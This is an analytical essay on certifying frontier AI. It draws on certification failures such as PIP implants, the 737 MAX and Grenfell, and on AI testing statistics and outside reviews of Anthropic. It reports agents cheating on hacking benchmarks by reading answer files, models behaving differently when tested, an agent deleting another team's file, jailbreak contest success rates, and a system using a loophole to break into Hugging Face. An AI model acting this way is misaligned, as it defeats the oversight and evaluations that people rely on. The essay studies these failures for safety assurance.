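Ontario's newer programme began in November 2019, a few months before the pandemic, and was not designed for one. Once the researchers counted COVID-19 claims, the first group of participants did no better than other firms over four years. In the first year, their lost-time claims were 23% higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The organisers added pandemic topics during 2020. Employers could not fully control infections at work, so the results do not simply show that the programme failed. But the firms' gains were in the kinds of injury that safety managers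 already knew how to prevent, and the worst dangers from a new AI model may not be of that kind.

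## Certified products and firms that failed

Courts and public inquiries can often find out how a dangerous product kept its certificate for years, because they can demand internal emails, purchase records and sworn testimony. Averages over thousands of firms lack this detail. Investigators have examined certificates for breast implants, an airliner, cladding panels, a clothing factory and an internet security company closely enough to establish what the certifiers looked at and where the danger lay.

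### Breast implants filled with unapproved silicone

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, as its certifier. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system from 1997 and the design of its implants from 2004. PIP told TÜV Rheinland that it filled the implants with a medical gel from the supplier Nusil, but from October 2002 it secretly used its own gel, made from raw materials not intended for medical use.

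*Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), a report by the French health products agency Afssaps, lists 12 TÜV audits of the implant maker PIP between July 1997 and January 2010. All 12 ended favourably, although six took place after PIP's fraud began, and the last finished seven weeks before French inspectors uncovered it. Afssaps estimated that about 30,000 women in France had received PIP's silicone implants by then.

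TÜV described its job as reviewing documents, questioning staff and tracing sample batches. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid its own gel. But in 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel, yet made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) concluded that comparing the gel bought with the implants made would have exposed an obvious mismatch over several years.

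TÜV replied that PIP bought many materials for many products and might have been using old stock, so the comparison made sense only if there was already reason for suspicion. The EU rules of the time partly supported this argument. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), certifiers had no general duty to visit unannounced, test implants or read business records, but they did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* stresses that the criminal courts treated the certifier as a victim of the fraud, even while civil courts argued over its liability.

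The warnings came from outside the audit system. A surgeon in Marseille reported ruptured implants from July 2008 and wrote to Afssaps that November and again in October 2009, but did not get an answer until March 2010. In November 2009 an expert who advised the agency forwarded photographs of drums that did not come from Nusil. The agency then sent an inspector, but gave PIP five days' notice because it did not yet suspect fraud. The inspector had seen a photograph the day before, and he still found the wrong gel. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, he later admitted in court that he might have missed it without the photographs. Afssaps also doubts that an unannounced inspection would necessarily have uncovered the fraud, so knowing what to look for may have mattered more than surprise.

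Incident data had not revealed the problem with PIP's implants. By the end of 2009, surgeons had reported ruptures in 0.11% of its silicone implants, less than the 0.12% for one competitor. Including PIP's own reports raised its figure to 0.61%, but the agency attributed the increase to over-reporting, since most other manufacturers did not report their ruptures. After the agency banned the implants, reports from surgeons pushed the rate above 1%, and many of the newly reported ruptures had happened in 2008 and 2009. A regulator that relies on incident counts can therefore mistake evidence of a dangerous product for diligent reporting, or learn of the incidents too late.

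TÜV suspended the certificate for PIP's silicone implants on 26 March 2010, ten days after the inspection began, and withdrew all of the company's certificates on 6 April. In its *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013), the European Commission told notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced and, where a raw material might be swapped, to compare the quantity bought with the quantity of finished products. Certifiers that skip random checks now risk losing their designation, according to EUbusiness (2013). The reform did not change who pays. Manufacturers pay for the surprise visits, which are required only once every three years, according to MedTech Intelligence.

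### A late change to the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first 737 MAX. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), it was the 12th derivative of the 737, so Boeing needed only an amendment to an existing certificate. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, according to the committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). In both crashes a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots.

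The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. The House committee's final report on the 737 MAX listed this "conflicted representation" among five main factors, alongside production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The report also blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but Boeing later admitted some of the central facts.

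Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff.

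Aviation already had the kind of numerical risk limit that AI standards lack. A failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Whether this limit applied to an MCAS failure depended on an assumption that Boeing controlled, about how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would react within seconds and put the failure in a less serious category, which allowed the software to rely on one sensor at a time. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react and had judged the result catastrophic.

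After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that about 15 more could follow over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, later than most other countries.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who put improper pressure on them face fines. The FAA still delegates work to these employees because it does not have enough engineers to do it all. The Act dealt mainly with design. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, a production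 fault that no design review could have found.

### Cladding tests that the certifier never saw

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The tower's cladding panels had a core of flammable polyethylene. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had sold them with the support of a certificate that the British Board of Agrément issued in January 2008. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that Arconic sent this certificate to the cladding contractor in April 2014 to support the use of the panels on the tower.

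Builders can rivet such panels flat to a wall or use them folded into trays called cassettes. The riveted form had a respectable fire rating, Euroclass B. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* says that from early 2005 Arconic had test data showing that cassettes, the form later used at Grenfell, reacted to fire in a very dangerous way.

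Arconic gave the BBA only the riveted result, although its contract required it to supply "all test data". In Arconic's defence, its witness said the BBA had never asked about the other test during its audits, the trade magazine Inside Housing reported. The certificate contained a diagram of both forms, so a reader could easily assume that the good rating covered cassettes too. Inside Housing also found in the inquiry's evidence that an Arconic technical manager had told a salesman to keep the shortfall "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!".

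The BBA nearly corrected the certificate before the fire, for an unrelated reason. In 2016 a reviewer learned that Arconic did not make the cassettes itself and recommended excluding them from the certificate. Inside Housing reported that the new version appeared in August 2017, two months after the fire. Arconic's British sales manager was warned in February 2014 that customers should not rely on the European fire rating in the certificate, but according to Inside Housing she was still using the document to win sales two months later.

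The inquiry found dishonesty among the insulation makers as well. Kingspan kept relying on a 2005 fire test to sell its K15 insulation for tall buildings after changing how it made the product. Celotex passed a large fire test in 2014 using fire-resisting boards that it left out of its description of the tested wall. The inquiry also criticised the BBA and the Building Research Establishment, the laboratory that ran such tests, for their part in letting dangerous products onto the market.

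The government banned combustible cladding on new tall residential buildings in 2018, and Parliament created a building safety regulator in 2022. The inquiry went further, recommending that manufacturers give a new construction regulator the full testing history of a product and that every certificate include the test results it is based on. If those rules had applied in 2008, Arconic would have broken the law by leaving out the cassette test.

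### A factory in Karachi and an issuer of website certificates

In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. RINA relied on an audit by a local subcontractor. About three weeks later a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. A Karachi court decided in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire after the owners refused to pay extortion money. The auditors could not have foreseen the arson, but workers need a way out of a burning building whatever the cause of the fire.

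Clothing brands and unions later turned to a different arrangement. They signed a binding agreement for Bangladesh in 2013 and extended it to Pakistan in 2023. Independent engineers inspect the factories and publish their findings, and brands must stop buying from any factory that refuses to make repairs.

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, sold digital certificates, which prove to a browser that a website is genuine. Outside auditors had certified its procedures. Hackers broke in during June 2011 and issued themselves more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to intercept the traffic of internet users in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and found that the critical servers had no antivirus protection and that one weak password gave access to all of them. DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it could find,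 but it did not disclose the intrusion.

The secret came out in late August, when an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser got a warning. Chrome contained its own list of Google's genuine keys, so it could recognise the forgery without relying on DigiNotar. Within days Google, Mozilla and Microsoft had stopped their browsers from accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and by the end of September the company was bankrupt. The browser makers had no contract with DigiNotar and received no fee from it, and the victims were their own users. The browser makers later required issuers to record new certificates in public logs, where anyone can spot a forgery.

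### How the certificates outlasted safety

| Case | How long the certificate stood while the danger existed | What exposed the danger |
|---|---|---|
| PIP implants | 7 years and 5 months | Reports from surgeons and a tip-off |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2 years | Two crashes |
| Grenfell cladding | 9 years and 7 months | A fire |
| Ali Enterprises | About 3 weeks | A fire |
| DigiNotar | About 10 weeks | A browser's own check |

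Routine audits did not expose the danger in any of the five cases. The reasons overlap, and most could recur in AI development.

The Grenfell panel was tolerable in one form but lethal in another, and Arconic's certificate misled people partly because it didn't make clear which form it covered. An AI developer may similarly test a model as a chat assistant, while customers connect it to their email, code and bank accounts. A certificate for a model would have to state which tools and safeguards the tested version had, and sellers would have to pass that information on to customers.

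**Evidence from the client.** PIP, Boeing and Arconic each controlled most of what the assessor knew. Frontier AI developers have similar control, since they run most of the tests on their own models and choose what to publish. The remedy adopted after PIP has a fairly good equivalent for AI, which is to check the tests a developer reports against its records. A developer that reports 2,000 attacks on each of 50 safeguards should have 100,000 logged conversations and a matching bill for computing power that its cloud supplier can confirm. An auditor who starts from the logs could also find failed tests that the developer left out of its report. But a log confirms only that a test took place, and the developer could still have chosen an easy one.

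An unproven case from 2026 concerns the evidence behind SOC 2 reports, which accountants issue and AIUC now combines with its tests of AI agents. An anonymous report accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of skipping major requirements while leading its clients to believe they complied. The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that the founders call the accusations fabricated and that the start-up investor Y Combinator has removed Delve from its programme. Chio (2026), who runs a company in a related business, takes the affair as a sign of how little evidence supports such reports in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Separately, the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says accountants who review each other's work need to watch for new risks as the number of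 SOC 2 reports grows.

**Changes after the assessment.** PIP changed its gel, Kingspan changed its insulation, and Boeing made MCAS more powerful without telling everyone who needed to know. AI developers change their products far more often, but a model is easier to check for changes than a gel. An assessor can compute a digital fingerprint of the tested model and use it to check that the company is running the same file. The fingerprint would not reveal changes to the filters or instructions around the model, so the assessor would need to record those separately.

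**Warnings may not reach the certifier.** The surgeon in Marseille wrote to PIP and the health agency, but TÜV sent its yearly audit reports to PIP and not to the agency, so neither TÜV nor the agency could compare the surgeon's warnings with the audits. Users, outside researchers and employees will probably be the first to notice many faults in AI models, and a certifier that visits once a year will learn of those faults only if somebody has a duty to report them.

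Certifiers and regulators can be slow to withdraw approval. The BBA took more than a year to narrow a certificate, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after a crash. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, faster than surgeons can remove a faulty implant from every patient. But nobody can recall every copy of a model that has been published for anyone to download. Withdrawal is also harder when many people depend on a product. Mozilla at first kept trusting the certificates that DigiNotar had issued for the Dutch government, because so many public services relied on them. Thousands of products may rely on one frontier model, so a certifier would face similar pressure to delay.

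Companies that distribute AI models, such as cloud platforms and app stores, could play the role that browser makers played against DigiNotar. They do not need a court's permission to refuse to offer a model. But they are less independent than the browser makers were. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested billions of dollars in the company.

### Failures without a failure rate

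Inquiries are held after disasters, so their findings can't show how often certificates fail. Organisations around the world hold roughly a million ISO 9001 certificates. If only one in 10,000 of them hid a serious fraud, there would still be 100 scandals, and no inquiry would examine the other 999,900 certificates. Inquiries also don't count the faults that manufacturers quietly fixed because an audit was coming. The cases show that certification can fail in these ways, but not whether uncertified implants or panels would have been worse.

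Aviation is the best reason not to dismiss certification. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, making flying about 39 times safer. The later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. All large airliners had to pass type certification throughout, so certification is at least compatible with a very good safety record, even where manufacturers do much of the assessment themselves.

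Certification's share of the improvement is unclear, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control improved at the same time. The certificate is also only one part of the aviation safety system. Governments can ground an aircraft, and independent investigators examine each serious accident and publish the causes, so a fault in one airline's aircraft can lead to repairs in every other airline's. The FAA can rewrite its requirements after an accident and apply them to aircraft already in service. A voluntary certificate for an AI developer comes with none of these safeguards, so the aviation record is better evidence for the whole system than for the certificate alone.

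## Whether general-purpose models can be tested well enough to certify

A decisive check was available for both the breast implants and the cladding, but it is much less clear what check would show whether a general-purpose model is safe. A certifier can ask a model thousands of questions and get no dangerous answers, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many questions it asked and how closely they resemble real use.

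### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

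After 1,000 trials without a failure, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion requests a day would still give 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The samples of 300 to 1,000 questions in China's GB/T 45654 are far too small to establish a rate this low, even with a perfect score.

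A developer can easily generate three million short answers, but somebody has to judge them. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people will have to read about 3,000 harmless answers. If it also misses half of the dangerous ones, the developer needs twice as many trials. Long tasks are far more expensive. One recent hacking test cost $168 per run, so three million runs would cost about $500 million.

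Engineers of safety-critical software met the same limit long ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) consider targets like the airliner limit of one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion flight hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, if nothing else is known about it. Running several versions side by side does not overcome the limit, because engineers cannot assume that the versions will fail independently.

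### Users, attackers and unknown conditions

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of later use. Aircraft engineers know the speeds and altitudes at which their software will operate, but nobody can sample next year's requests to a general-purpose model, because customers have not yet built the products that will send them. Suppose a model never fails in the 99.9% of its eventual uses that a test covers, but fails one time in ten in the remaining 0.1%. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one-in-a-million bound that three million clean trials seemed to establish.

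Attackers make the problem worse by looking for failures on purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security start-up Gray Swan, describes a competition in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break models' safeguards. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, compared with 3.4% in a similar contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute. The two contests used different models and targets, so the two rates do not measure progress.

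An average of this kind hides large differences between attackers. Nearly three-quarters of the people in the November competition never succeeded, though many of them may have given up early. The other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. Even the most resistant model was broken by 0.3% of messages, and participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. At that rate, if attempts were independent, a typical participant would have broken it nearly four times.

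An attacker who finds a working method can also publish it, and then others can use it without searching. A certifier would therefore learn more from how much effort an attack takes than from a failure rate. Another team can challenge a claim such as "Ten experienced testers spent 200 hours each and found no general way round the safeguard" by trying to find one.

Developers' own figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a collection of cyber attacks on its safeguards, a large improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the collection consists of attacks, the remaining 8.5% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The figure also does not show how the model will handle an attack that nobody has invented yet. OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse, and it retests the model against attacks from earlier testing periods to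 guard against old faults returning.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, and more trials of the same kind would not correct for that.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it may measure something other than what its name suggests. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), the largest recent review, had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a 500-question test, for example, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, so a model that scores 91% against a pass mark of 90% has not clearly passed.

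Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed in 41.5% of runs but solved the task honestly in only 26.1%. In the other passes they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's files. Explicit warnings reduced cheating substantially, but eight models still passed by cheating under the harshest instructions, and four models cheated more after being warned.

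Earlier audits found much less cheating. NIST detected it in 0.3% of its logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench, while about 15% of all attempts in Kouremetis's ordinary runs were dishonest passes. The models and test conditions differed, however. NIST also warns that its transcript-reading tool may miss cases, and a certifier who looks only at scores would detect none.

The problem extends beyond one company's tests. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5, based on 475 runs each. These differences could be due to chance, so a certifier could not use them to rank the models.

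Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and how harmful it is to overlook this depends on the purpose of the test. A certifier who misses the cheating will be too cautious if the test is for a dangerous ability, but too generous if a hospital wants to know whether an agent can do its job.

Old questions can inflate scores as well. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws discovered in the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the perfect score was a poor guide to how the model would handle newly discovered flaws.

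### Tests that separate models

Standard tests can still distinguish between models. Gray Swan's tracker tests 20 models in 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. A customer who plans to give an agent access to company files has good reason to prefer a model with a low cheating rate.

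Gray Swan says it runs its tests on each new release and publishes every result, so a developer can't hide a failure by switching to a more lenient tester.

The number of scenarios limits how far the results generalise. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, which gives a better estimate for that situation but adds no new situations. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of everything an agent might face, and a model never cheated in any of them, it could still cheat in up to 11% of situations. But the testers chose the scenarios themselves, so the 11% bound is only a rough guide.

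Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues for public tests. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he points out that the encryption methods protecting American government systems are public, and that people trust them for that reason. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train a model to answer published questions without making it safer, while publishing an encryption method does not weaken it. A certifier could publish its methods and retired questions while keeping the current questions secret.

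### Pass marks that age within months

The AI Security Institute also runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range with weak defences. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and has no deliberately planted way in.

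AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
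| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The institute's chief executive said it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". A standard that relied on Zero Energy would have needed a harder test as soon as the standard came into use. But the two models still differ in time and cost, so a certifier could keep an ageing test useful for longer by recording these as well as success or failure.

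The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. They also depend heavily on the setup. In Irregular's earlier outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the same model that later broke into Zero Energy every time made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

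It is much easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough for 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time under the conditions tested. Showing that a model almost never does something takes thousands or millions of runs, and a tester with a better method may still get a different answer. Tests therefore give a government better grounds for restricting the most dangerous models than they give a certifier for approving the rest.

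### Machine-checked proof

For some software, a certifier can rely on proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. A proof covers every input within its scope, including any that an attacker might choose. In this project, the scope was all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 2^500,000,000.

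The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of varied data and check for crashes. The team turned these tests into precise statements, roughly that for any input below the size limit the program finishes normally, with no crash or memory error. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a separate program checked every step. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 places where data enters the tested code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

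No person could review 180 million lines, but a program can check the proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the checker is a small program that engineers have verified, and that it rejects any invalid proof, whoever wrote it. This also removes most of the problem of paying the certifier, because a sceptical buyer can rerun the checker.

The proofs assume that Anthropic's description of the computer is accurate. They cover RISC-V processors, but x86 processors are far more widely used. A week later, however, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers an x86 program from start to finish.

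A more lasting limit is that the property to be proved must be stated precisely. A compression library that never crashes can still return the wrong data. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults of this kind, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Nobody can prove that such faults are absent until someone writes the rules down, and nobody knows how to do this for "the model gives no meaningful help to someone planning an attack". An explanation of how a nerve agent works can be harmful or harmless depending on who reads it, what they already know and what they intend to do, none of which is in the model.

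Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around a model. An engineer could try to prove that an agent's payment tool never transfers more than a set amount, whatever instructions the model sends. But the proven property has to cover every step that could lead to harm. Taylor describes how, during a hacking evaluation in 2026, a system built on OpenAI's models used a security loophole to get into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof about the test environment's code would not have stopped this if it didn't cover the part with the loophole.

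### When a change should trigger a new test

Taylor puts the release cycle of frontier AI at about six months, which would mean roughly six new models during a three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The true number may be much higher, since Gray Swan's tracker has reports on three Gemini 4 models dated within nine days of each other in November 2026.

A model can change while keeping its name. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three of ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, on industrial control systems, that no earlier model had solved. A certificate for "Claude Mythos Preview" would therefore have to specify which version the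 certifier tested.

A certificate could instead expire when something relevant changes:

| Event | What the certifier should repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | All tests of the model and its safeguards |
| The developer changes a filter or the standing instructions | Safeguard tests, including all known attacks |
| The agent gets a new tool or wider permissions | Tests of the agent and its access controls |
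| Someone publishes a new attack that works | Safeguard tests, even though the model has not changed |
| Testers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| A serious incident occurs | The tests that should have predicted it |

Under the rule of three, such retesting requires a very large number of trials when a claim concerns very rare failures. Three million clean trials of the old model do not count towards the new one unless the developer can show that the two behave alike in the relevant respects. For ordinary tests, the certifier's main difficulty is having a good test ready. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days in November, after spending five months building the range.

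Strict triggers for retesting could also do harm. A developer that had to wait for a certifier before repairing a filter might leave a known vulnerability open for weeks. A better rule would let the developer make urgent repairs at once and mark the certificate as provisional until the certifier had tested them.

Taylor would also do some of the testing during training. Chip makers measure a wafer at each step of production, so they learn which step went wrong while they can still act on it, whereas testers mostly examine AI models at the end. Earlier tests would give a developer more time to respond, though the certifier would still have to examine the finished model.

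### Claims a certifier can sign

A certifier can already attest that a security control exists, such as a limit on what an agent may delete, and that it withstood specified attacks. For some controls, it could also have a proof. It can attest that a particular version of a model passed a stated test on a stated date, if someone has checked the logs for cheating and the certificate gives the margin of error. Taylor wants government buyers to demand such evidence, showing which limits the tester checked, how, and with how much uncertainty. He cites the American scheme for validating encryption modules, which NIST has run since 1995 and which he thinks created a market for trustworthy modules.

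"This model cannot do X" is a weaker claim. It may hold for a while if skilled testers have tried hard to make the model do X with the safeguards off, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy did not predict how its successors would perform. No certifier can currently support the claim that a general-purpose model is safe in general use. Supporting it would require either a representative sample of future uses and attacks or a proof of a property that nobody has defined.

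The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* discusses proposals to certify models against specific claims and warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential risks. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. A developer that may choose which claims to certify will prefer the ones its model can pass, so someone else should choose them.

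## The first outside assessments of frontier AI developers

No certifier has yet attested that a frontier developer's models are safe, but during 2026 developers invited a few outside groups to examine their safety claims using evidence that the public cannot see. These groups issued no certificates, but their work is the best available guide to how many people a serious certification of such a company would need, what they would have to see, and how much of it they could publish.

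METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did much of the early outside assessment of frontier AI developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Later assessments covered Anthropic and OpenAI in more detail.

### A second opinion on Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic completed a report on the catastrophic risks from its models. One part deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

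Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. According to some of them, the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and severe misalignment that it has missed is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. Others are about whether safeguards would limit the damage if Anthropic were wrong. A reviewer can dispute the claims one at a time, which is much harder to do with a general statement that a company manages its risks.

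Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning but not check it against the company's records. They call their review "relatively lightweight".

The outside assessors' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A pass/fail certificate would have recorded that they agreed with Anthropic but not why. The reason matters because an assurance based on limited abilities no longer holds once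 those abilities improve.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A certifier who had read only the published report would have rated that monitoring too highly.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. This reflects well on Anthropic, but a veto is still a problem because readers may never learn that a company blocked a critical review, just as buyers never learn about a firm's failed attempts when it shops for a certificate.

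### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

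METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

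METR used Anthropic's own limit rather than a stricter one, but publicly questioned whether the company was still within it. A certifier would have found that awkward to act on, because "plausible" is probably not enough to record a nonconformity.

Readers cannot settle the question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers whether those conclusions depended on anything redacted.

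Anthropic had announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff now had employee-like access, that it could not veto their reports, and that it could require only narrow redactions. Redactions with a narrow purpose can evidently still cover most of the key evidence. The lightweight review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, was published in full, while the assessment with far better access had much of its supporting evidence redacted, probably because evaluators who see more confidential information have more to leave out.

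### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

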